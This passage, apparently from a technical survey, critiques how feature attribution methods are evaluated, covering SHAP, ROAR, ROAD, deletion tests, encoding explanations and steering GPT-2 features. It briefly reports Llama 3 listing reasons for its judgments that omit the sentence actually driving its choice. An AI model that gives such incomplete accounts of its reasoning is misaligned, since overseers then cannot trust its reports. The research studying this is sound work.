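A pass shows that the scores react to the model. It doesn't show that they react correctly. Suppose we re-initialize the small model, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, and get −2·x1 − x2·x3 + 3·x4. At x = (1, 1, −1, 1), compare SHAP with a rule that computes the SHAP scores and then swaps those of x1 and x4:

| Rule | Original model | Random model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | (2, −0.5, −0.5, 0) | (−2, 0.5, 0.5, 3) | −0.33 |
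| SHAP with x1 and x4 swapped | (0, −0.5, −0.5, 2) | (3, 0.5, 0.5, −2) | −0.33 |

The correlations are equal because rearranging both lists in the same way doesn't change how well they agree. So the weight check can't distinguish between the two rules on any model, although the second one attributes the postcode's influence to income in the credit example.

Sarpong and Commey call the two checks necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Even "necessary" is too strong if it means the map must change a lot in every experiment. A faithful method can't return the same scores for two models that differ in the kind of dependence on the input that the scores are meant to measure. To apply this requirement, we have to know how the models differ.

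### Models with a known answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of a network by hand. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it decides which of several target colours covers the most pixels in an image. For each target colour (R, G, B) it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where I_R(r) is 1 if r equals R and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other two. C is 1 only if all three values match. The network then adds up the matches for each colour. Every pixel in a target colour therefore matters, and all such pixels matter equally.

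Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant pixels that the attribution covers. The pass mark was 0.5:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for networks | passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive and negative scores separately |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | pass with the true background colour as the baseline, fail with a wrong one |
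| LIME | passes or fails depending on how software divides the image into regions |
| Grad-CAM | passes on positive contributions, the only ones it is meant to show |

The baseline result is weaker evidence about integrated gradients than it seems. The true background was a very dark grey, and the wrong baseline was black. To imitate trained networks, one version of the network behaves unpredictably on colours outside its data, including black. In that version, replacing a grey background pixel with black can change the output, so a nonzero score for that pixel may be correct as a measure of its effect relative to a black baseline.

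Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained their networks normally but controlled the data. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds carried no information about the labels. Then they altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network can beat 50% accuracy on new images only by using the altered region.

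Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy above 95%. For these, they expected nearly all of the absolute attribution to fall in the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Scores spread evenly over the image would have put 40% there.

But a perfect classifier can also use other features, as long as they never change its decision. Let w be +1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and add nine irrelevant features that are also +1 or −1:

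$$f = 10\,w + x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_9$$

The sign of f always equals w, so the accuracy is 100%. If the features are independent and average zero, the SHAP scores have a size of 10 for w and 1 for each other feature. These scores are exactly right, but the watermark gets only 10/19, or 53%, of the attribution. SHAP's 69% could therefore be partly a correct description of the networks.

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network reached 97% accuracy, but only 8.6% of its total attention weight fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. This network combines each word with its neighbours before it computes attention, so information about an article can reach the output through other positions. That probably explains much of why the attention weights failed to highlight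 the articles, and it is a good reason not to read attention weights as attributions.

### Regions that cannot matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, set up a network so that parts of the input could not affect the output. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and passed each one through the network separately, with its own classifier at the end. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution of that score to them is wrong. The bottom-right photograph had the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight everything that looks like the class.

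The test covered 2,000 attributions per method on two standard architectures. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were nearly perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM assigned importance to both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages the gradients over the whole grid before applying them to the feature maps, which erases where they came from.

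Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?*, left a trained network alone and generated inputs for it. They started with an image of random noise and optimized two patches in it. Patch A raises the score of class a. Patch N raises the score of another class, b, but is meant to have no effect on class a. To generate patch N, they minimized

$$L_b + \big[\Phi_a(A,N) - \Phi_a(A)\big]^2 + \big[\Phi_a(N) - \Phi_a(\varnothing)\big]^2$$

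where L_b is small when patch N activates class b, and Φ_a is the network's score for class a with the listed patches present. They repeated this for 1,000 inputs and measured how much of the attribution for class a went to patch N, relative to the total:

| Method | Attribution to the null patch |
|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
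| Gradient | 0.835 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

(Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. With signed scores, the ratio can exceed 1.)

The order is almost the reverse of what Rao and colleagues found. Grad-CAM's two results are consistent, though, because it went wrong when the irrelevant region looked like the class it was explaining, and patch N looks like a different class.

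The gradient and integrated gradients did poorly, even though both provably meet the null condition, because the network doesn't ignore patch N. Removing a patch that was supposed to have no effect still changed the output by about 7% on average. Even if removing the whole patch had no effect, single pixels in it could have effects that cancel, and the output could react to small changes in the patch. The experiment therefore shows only that these methods credit pixels in a patch with little total effect. That doesn't support the conclusion by Khakzar and colleagues that both methods attribute to null features. The grid test is stronger evidence about the null condition, because its irrelevant regions have no effect at all.

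### From built models to trained ones

If a method fails on a built model, that refutes the claim that it works on every model of that type. Zhang and colleagues use their test for this purpose and say that passing it does not establish the claim. They also concede that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones and that they did not test transformers, the architecture behind language models.

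Whether a failure will also happen on a trained network depends on its cause. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the image in every network, so we should expect it to confuse similar objects in trained networks too. A failure caused by an unusual colour in a hand-set network may not recur.

Success generalizes less well. In the bird experiments, SHAP's performance depended strongly on the type of alteration, and it assigned more importance to watermarks that were easier to see. So even within one architecture and one set of photographs, doing well on an obvious watermark didn't guarantee doing well on a faint one, which is the kind an engineer would most need help to find.

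A network trained on data with a known rule can learn a different rule, so it is not a reliable substitute for a hand-set network. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A map that left out the centre would have been correct, but it would have failed a test based on the intended rule.

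Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train similar models that must use a known feature and check that the attribution method finds it. This is the most useful of these tests for a practitioner because the architecture and images can match the real case, but it covers only the artefacts that someone thought to plant.

### Models of similar accuracy

A Rashomon set is a group of models with similar accuracy. These models often have different attributions, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* examines whether those differences reflect real differences between the models. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers who don't know a program's correct output check that its outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other.

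The experiment started with 85 models for each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of red wine ratings. It kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. It then shifted features by a fixed amount and checked five relations between the scores and the outputs. The table shows how often each relation failed:

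| Relation | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
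| Shifting a feature with a score near zero has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features have the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The relation in the third row holds only if two comparisons come out right, one for each model. If both were coin tosses, it would fail 75% of the time, which is close to what happened. So when two models had different top features, a user could learn almost nothing from the difference about which model was more sensitive to which feature. The paper suggests that such differences often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

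That may be unfair to SHAP, because the test measures sensitivity by adding the same amount to each feature, and SHAP scores are not slopes. For example, if f = 2·x1 + x2 and the features are independent and average zero, the exact SHAP scores at the point (0.1, 1) are 0.2 and 1, but adding 0.5 to x1 moves the output twice as far as adding 0.5 to x2. The relations in the first and last rows both fail here, although the SHAP scores give the two contributions correctly. LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, which may be why LIME did at least as well as SHAP in both rows.

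The top feature also rarely differed between models, changing in 10% to 12% of comparisons for SHAP and 3% or less for LIME. For wine, LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every model and input. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may miss differences between the models, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The models also weren't very varied, since all 16 housing models used gradient boosting.

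### Rankings under collinearity

A claim from 2026 goes further, holding that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, that is, when some of them are close to linear functions of others. On a natural reading, the three words mean the following:

- *Faithful*: if a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
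- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for all models of equal accuracy.
- *Complete*: the ranking orders every pair of features and allows no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

Let x2 be a copy of x1. The models 2·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2 give the same output on all real data, so they are equally accurate, but the first relies more on x1 and the second more on x2. A faithful ranking has to put x1 first for the first model and x2 first for the second, so it can't be stable across equally accurate models.

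So the contradiction follows from the definitions whenever two equally accurate models rely on the features in different orders. Collinearity can produce such models, but they also exist without it. If the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise, and the two features are independent with equal variance, the models 1.1·x1 + x2 and x1 + 1.1·x2 are equally accurate but rank the features differently. Collinearity makes the disagreement larger, because we can move all the weight from one feature to its copy without losing accuracy.

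Whether retraining can reverse the ranking of a feature and its copy depends on how the models are trained. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, gives a feature and its copy equal weights every time, so retraining never reverses their order. A boosted tree has to pick one of the two for each split that uses them. If it breaks ties at random, either feature is equally likely to end up more important, so a fixed ranking of the two is wrong for half of the models in which their importance differs.

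Interventional SHAP suits someone auditing a single deployed model, who doesn't need stability because the other models aren't in use. Someone studying the data may prefer conditional SHAP, which gives both models the same scores but leaves the two features tied.

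## Checks that change the input

The most common check on an attribution removes features from the input and leaves the model unchanged. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring features should change the output most.

### Removing features in order

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features of one input from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as zero or its average over the data. Then replace the next one, and continue until none are left.
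3. Run the model after each replacement and record the output.
4. Do the same with the features in random order, and compare.

A good ranking makes the output fall faster than a random one does. The usual summary is the average output over all the steps (the area under the curve), where lower is better. The insertion test instead starts from a blank input and restores the top features first, so higher is better.

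Here is the deletion test for the small model, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, at x = (1, 1, −1, 1), with zero as the neutral value:

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: x1, x4, x2, x3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| SHAP with x1 and x4 swapped: x4, x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

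Beating a random removal order is an easy test to pass. The swapped scores do so by a wide margin even though they put the unused x4 first, because x1 is still removed before x2 and x3.

Setting features to zero causes no problems in the small model. In a network trained on intact images, however, the output may drop because the altered image is unlike the training data, not because the missing pixels mattered.

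Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took ResNet-50, a network that correctly classifies 76.68% of test photographs from the ImageNet collection, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

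### Retraining on the altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues created a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, and train new networks on the altered images. An attribution scores better when the new networks are less accurate.

On ImageNet and two smaller datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and mostly did worse. Two methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores over such copies.

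Retraining produces a different network from the one we wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, either the pixels weren't useful to the original network or other pixels hold the same information.

ROAR can give a faithful attribution a bad score when features are redundant, which is a serious problem for a test of faithfulness. Suppose f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1. A faithful attribution ranks x1 first, so ROAR removes x1 and retrains the model. The retrained model learns to use x2 and loses no accuracy. Because ROAR scores an attribution by how much accuracy drops, the faithful attribution gets the worst possible score.

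The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR have a similar problem. Each input has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on synthetic data with 16 features. The label depends on whether a variable z is positive, and only the first four features carry information about z. All 16 contain shared noise as well as separate noise of their own. The paper fits a linear model and tests a ranking intended to be the worst possible, which puts the 12 features without signal first. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy soon fell. With retraining, accuracy held up until the features with signal began to be removed. The paper concludes that only ROAR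 showed that the ranking was bad.

But we can work out the weights of the fitted model. They are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

which is generally nonzero for the other 12 features as well. The model uses them to subtract the shared noise from the first four. Removing them damages the model's accuracy because the model depends on them. So the deletion test was right about the model, and ROAR was right about which features carry information in the data.

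### What the retrained network can pick up

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. Imagine that the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR cuts a hole where the object was, and the retrained network only has to look for the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, use this example and split what the altered image x′ reveals about the class C into parts:

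$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and M is the mask that records which pixels are missing. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information leaked by the shape of the missing region. The last term offsets this leak, but it is zero if the network can detect exactly which pixels are missing.

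ROAD (remove and debias) fills the holes left by removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the neighbouring pixels, which makes the holes hard to see. With this filling, attribution methods ranked much the same with and without retraining. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the time for one comparison from 100 minutes to 43 seconds.

The shape of an attribution map affects its result on both tests. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any attribution. When they removed scattered pixels, the retrained network was 71% accurate. When they removed a single rectangle at a random position, accuracy fell to 28%. A map made of solid patches therefore has an advantage over a speckled one, regardless of which describes the model better.

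They then blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. But it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, although some improvements were small.

Their proof that uninformative maps can score better under ROAR uses two features, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to x1. The attribution ranks first whichever feature the model relies on, which is x1 half the time and x2 the other half. ROAR sets the top-ranked feature to zero, and the best retrained classifier can then get 75% of the labels right. If every attribution instead ranks x1 first, regardless of the model, accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score. An attribution can therefore score well by identifying the feature that predicts the label in the data, even when the model relies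 on a different one.

### Negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason why respectable methods do badly under ROAR. The test removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with large negative scores stay in the image until the end. These features strongly affect the model's output, and the retrained network can use them.

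The small model gives an extreme example. Its SHAP scores are 2·x1 for x1, x2·x3/2 for both x2 and x3, and 0 for x4. We remove the top feature at every input by setting it to zero, and train a new model to predict the original output:

| Input | Top feature | What the new model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x1 | x1 is missing, so it was 1 |
| x1 = −1, x2·x3 = 1 | x2 or x3 (a tie) | one factor is missing, so the product was 1 |
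| x1 = −1, x2·x3 = −1 | x4 | nothing useful is missing |

The new model can recover every output exactly, so error-free SHAP scores get the worst possible result. If we rank by absolute score instead, x1 always comes first, and the new model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 4.

Cai and colleagues propose ranking features by absolute score when removing them. They also recommend the opposite test, which keeps the top features, removes the rest and checks that accuracy stays high. Duplicate features are less of a problem in this test, because a faithful attribution only has to keep enough information, not remove every copy of it. To stay closer to the original model, they retrain only its last layer, on a tenth of the data. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it partly addresses the objection that retraining produces a different model, since the other layers are unchanged.

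On three small image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues had found. In the new tests, integrated gradients came first every time. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests work, because they expected integrated gradients to do best on theoretical grounds. This reasoning is partly circular, since they judge the tests by whether they favour a method they already trusted. The tests also fill the removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage.

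Integrated gradients failed on Swin-T, a transformer image classifier, where it was almost indistinguishable from random. A smoothed version did well. Cai and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that features interact and their contributions cancel. Their example is f = (x1 − x2)², explained at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path between these points, x1 always equals x2, so the slope is zero and both features score zero, although changing either one alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

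One proposed explanation is that smoothing helps by averaging over many paths. But it can't help in this example. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to zero, and any average that treats the features alike gives them equal scores, so both stay at zero. The cause of the failure on Swin-T is still unknown.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

People usually see a few highlighted words or pixels rather than a full list of scores, and the choice of what to highlight can itself carry information. For example, a system could explain a diagnosis by showing the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and hair colour whenever a cold is likely. Neither fact is relevant to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

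Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call such explanations "encoding". Let v be the set of features shown, x_v their values, and E_v an indicator of whether the explanation chose that set. The explanation is encoding if the label y still depends on the choice once we know the values:

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

One of their examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation that shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 is encoding, because it uses c without showing it. The value shown matches the label 90% of the time, but a alone matches it only 70% of the time, as does b. The difference comes from knowing which of the two the explanation shows.

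We can compare it with two explanations that don't encode:

| Features shown | Accuracy left under ROAR (low is good) | EVAL-X (high is good) | STRIPE-X (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 (encoding) | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

ROAR doesn't detect the encoding explanation. Once whichever of a and b is relevant has been removed, the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label, so the encoding explanation ties with the full explanation in the last row.

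EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the true label given only the values shown. The probabilities come from a separate model trained on inputs with random features missing. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that this model can't adapt to the explanations it will judge, as ROAR's retrained networks can. In the example, the model gives the displayed value a 70% chance of matching the label, so the encoding explanation scores 0.9·ln 0.7 + 0.1·ln 0.3 = −0.44. This is below the score of the full explanation but above that of "always a". EVAL-X therefore detects encoding only when we compare the explanation's score with that of the best possible explanation. Among explanations that show only one feature, the encoding explanation scores highest.

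STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues developed, starts with the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)$$

The information term is about 0.10 in the example, and setting α to 20 puts the encoding explanation last. For a large enough α, every explanation that encodes provably scores below every one that doesn't. The penalty doesn't measure usefulness, so an explanation that always shows c, which predicts nothing by itself, also scores above the encoding one.

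SHAP can produce this encoding explanation. The exact SHAP values for the probability that the label is 1 have sizes of 0.3 for whichever of a and b is relevant, 0.1 for the other, and, for c, 0.2 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. The full list is accurate, but showing only the top feature gives a when c = 1 and b when c = 0.

Puli and colleagues also found encoding in practice. They built images in which a colour patch determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower picture of an animal. REAL-X, a method that learns to pick informative features, always chose the relevant picture and never the colour patch. They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge film reviews and list every word it based its choice on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives in the previous sentence. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that really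 described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did.

Selective highlighting can also make a prediction look more certain than it is. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies" because that word lowers the predicted risk, a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance.

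### The same output by another route

The deletion and insertion tests measure only the output, so they can't show whether the network reached it in the usual way. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) wrote an algorithm that searches directly for the pixel ranking with the best insertion score. On VGG16, a standard image classifier, it scored 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best of 11 published methods, but its maps were scattered fragments. The same kind of search, run on completely black images, made the networks they tested predict the requested class at least 92.8% of the time.

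To find out what was happening inside, they looked at the channels in the network's last feature layer, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. For each image, they switched off the channels that mattered most to the original prediction, one after another, until its probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off and measured how much of the score remained:

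$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

| Ranking | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight published methods | 0.36–0.42 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Direct search | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Direct search with ClipGrad | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. So the rankings from the direct search restored the prediction mostly through channels that had contributed little to it originally. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

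The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the search that would push an internal activation further from its value on the complete image. The strictest version brings ρ down to the normal range and succeeds on only 0.1% of black images, but the insertion score on VGG16 falls to 0.512. A looser version has a normal ρ of 0.42 on VGG16 but still succeeds on 95% of black images, so neither check is enough by itself.

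The experiment shows that a method can win the insertion test by exploiting it, though the values of ρ for ordinary attributions suggest that they mostly don't do this. The direct search also had the worst deletion score of all the methods on VGG16, so running both standard tests would already have raised suspicion. The search's ranking accurately identifies which pixels can restore the output, but it doesn't explain the original prediction.

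### Steering a language model

For language models, researchers can change internal features as well as words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. "Steering" means raising or lowering one of these features while the model runs.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the effects of steering in GPT-2 Small. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the internal features whether a film review was positive. They computed each feature's SHAP score for these classifiers. Then they steered 116 features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference moved between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The rank correlations were:

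| Scores | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural classifier | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP's two correlations with the size of the effect are statistically significant, but neither of its correlations with the direction is. For the neural classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third gradient-based method agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

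It is harder to judge SHAP from these results because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the steering acted on GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of a classifier would be a poor guide for steering if GPT-2 uses the features differently.

The direction test has a more basic flaw. Xie and Al-Moubayed used each feature's signed mean SHAP score over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, with weight w_j, that mean is

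$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \bar{b}_j)$$

where x̄_j is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences and b̄_j is its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the expected difference is zero, as it is for any SHAP attribution whose background matches the data. The sign of Φ_j is mostly sampling error. It could not have predicted the direction of steering even if every individual score was perfect. The weights of the classifier keep their signs, which is probably why they did better.

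Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scores for single sentences predicted direction better than averaged scores did, and they blame the averaging. But the single-sentence correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a phrase with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, this fell to 52%, hardly better than chance, although GPT-2's output moved in the right direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too little to notice. If so, switching off features one at a time could show no effect even when they have one as a group.

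### Testing the tests

The metrics have so many faults that it makes sense to test them too. Earlier work checked how often a metric rates a real attribution above a random one. That approach doesn't suit the written explanations that language models give for their answers, because random text isn't a believable explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit what the model treats as true. For example, they might edit one copy of a model to give Berlin as the capital of France and another to give London. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy but not the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first.

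One study tested seven metrics on four tasks and two models. A metric that chooses at random should be right half the time, and no metric did significantly better than that in all eight combinations of task and model. The most consistent metric checks whether the model's answer stays the same after its written reasoning is reworded. It was right 51% to 61% of the time, and significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations.

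Some of the lowest results come from Zaman and Srivastava's scoring, which counts a tie as a failure. Metrics that output only "faithful" or "unfaithful" often give both explanations the same verdict. One such metric had 0% accuracy, which random guessing would almost never produce. On a fact-checking task, another metric rose from 1% to 82% when they replaced its yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score. The edits also seem to have failed on the analogy task, where the models usually found the supposedly unfaithful explanation more probable. The fact-checking task, where the edits worked well, is better evidence, but the 82% came from one model, and the same metric reached only 28% on the other.

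These metrics are for evaluating written explanations, not attribution scores, so the numbers don't carry over to deletion or ROAR. The method could carry over if someone edited a model to depend on a known feature.

### Querying the model directly

All these tests change inputs to check whether an attribution is right. If we only want to know how the model responds to one feature, we can skip the attribution, vary that feature and run the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

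Strange inputs are less of a problem here, because the goal is to find the model's output for the changed input. The deletion test goes wrong because it uses the output for a strange input as evidence about ordinary ones.

A question about one specific change takes one extra run of the model. A question about the average effect of replacing a feature takes more. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and we replace the feature with m values drawn at random from the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

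$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough, however complicated the model is. A margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. Covering 20 features at once with the 0.05 margin takes 1,337 runs per feature, or 26,740 in total. That takes little computation for a credit model but a lot for a large language model, and testing every pixel of a photograph this way is infeasible.

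Random replacement can miss rare effects. If a feature affects the output at only one in 10,000 of its values, 738 runs will miss the effect 93% of the time.

Interactions are harder to deal with. Take the OR function and the function (x1 − x2)², both at the input (1, 1):

| Change | Effect on OR | Effect on (x1 − x2)² |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to 0 | 0 | +1 |
| x2 to 0 | 0 | +1 |
| both to 0 | −1 | 0 |

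Changing one feature at a time finds no effect in the OR function, where each input is a backup for the other. In (x1 − x2)² it finds both effects, but adding them up predicts a rise of 2 when both features change, and the output actually stays the same. Changing features in groups can hide effects that single changes reveal. We could find a single important feature among 1,024 in about ten runs by replacing half of them, then half of the half that mattered, and so on. But if the function is (x1 − x2)² and both features are in the same half, replacing them together hides both effects.

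To be safe, we would have to test combinations of features. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and over a million possible sets. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a feature with two backups. We can avoid most of this work if we know how the inputs are related. For example, if three fields on a form all reflect the applicant's income, we can change all three together in a single run.

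## Running the checks together on one model

No single check catches every fault, so we can learn more by running several on attributions whose faults we already know. The model is again f = 2·x1 + x2·x3, with independent features that are each +1 or −1 and an unused x4. The three attributions are:

- *Correct scores*: exact SHAP values, (2·x1, x2·x3/2, x2·x3/2, 0).
- *Swapped scores*: the same values with those of x1 and x2 exchanged, as would happen if a program mislabelled two columns.
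- *Coin tosses*: +1 or −1 for each feature at each input, from a random number generator with a fixed seed.

| Check | Correct | Swapped | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature has an expected signed mean of zero | pass | pass | pass |
| The scores add up to the output minus its average | pass | pass | fail |
| The decoy x4 scores zero at every input | pass | pass | fail |
| The scores change when a coefficient changes | pass | pass | fail |
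| A feature whose flip moves the output more has a larger absolute score | pass | fail | fail |
| On a second model, 2·x1 + x3, the ignored x2 scores zero | pass | fail | fail |

The swapped scores pass the first four checks because the swap doesn't change the sum of the scores, doesn't involve x4, and exchanges two averages that were both zero. When we change the coefficient of x1 from 2 to 3, the swapped scores change too.

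The coin tosses fail completeness at every input, since four tosses add up to an even number and the output is always odd. They fail the coefficient check because the fixed seed produces the same scores for any model. A new seed would change the scores, but it would also change them between two runs on the same model. So it's worth comparing two such runs before changing any coefficients.

Flipping x1 moves the output by 4, and flipping x2 moves it by 2. The correct scores, with sizes 2 and 0.5, rank the two features in the same order, and the swapped scores reverse it. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the predicted and actual changes. For single flips over all 16 inputs, it is 0.5 for the correct scores, 9.5 for the swapped ones and 10 for the coin tosses. Giving every feature a score of zero would result in 6, so the swapped scores are worse than no explanation.

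A stricter coefficient check would also catch the swap. If only the coefficient of x1 changed, only the score of x1 should change, but in the swapped attribution the score of x2 changes. In a neural network, one weight usually affects many features, so we rarely know which scores should change.

### Decoys in practice

The decoy x4 didn't reveal the swap because x4 wasn't one of the two swapped columns. The swap shows up on the second model in the table, which ignores x2. SHAP gives (2·x1, 0, x3, 0) for that model, and the swap moves 2·x1 to x2.

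We don't have to train that second model. If we wrap the original in a short program that always sets x2 to 1 before running it, the result is 2·x1 + x3, whatever value of x2 we supply. We can do the same with each feature in turn, which makes every real feature a decoy once:

| Frozen feature | Model | Swapped score of the frozen feature |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 2 + x2·x3 | 0.5 or −0.5 |
| x2 = 1 | 2·x1 + x3 | 2 or −2 |
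| x3 = 1 | 2·x1 + x2 | 0 |
| x4 = 1 | 2·x1 + x2·x3 | 0 |

The two nonzero rows identify the columns that the program confused.

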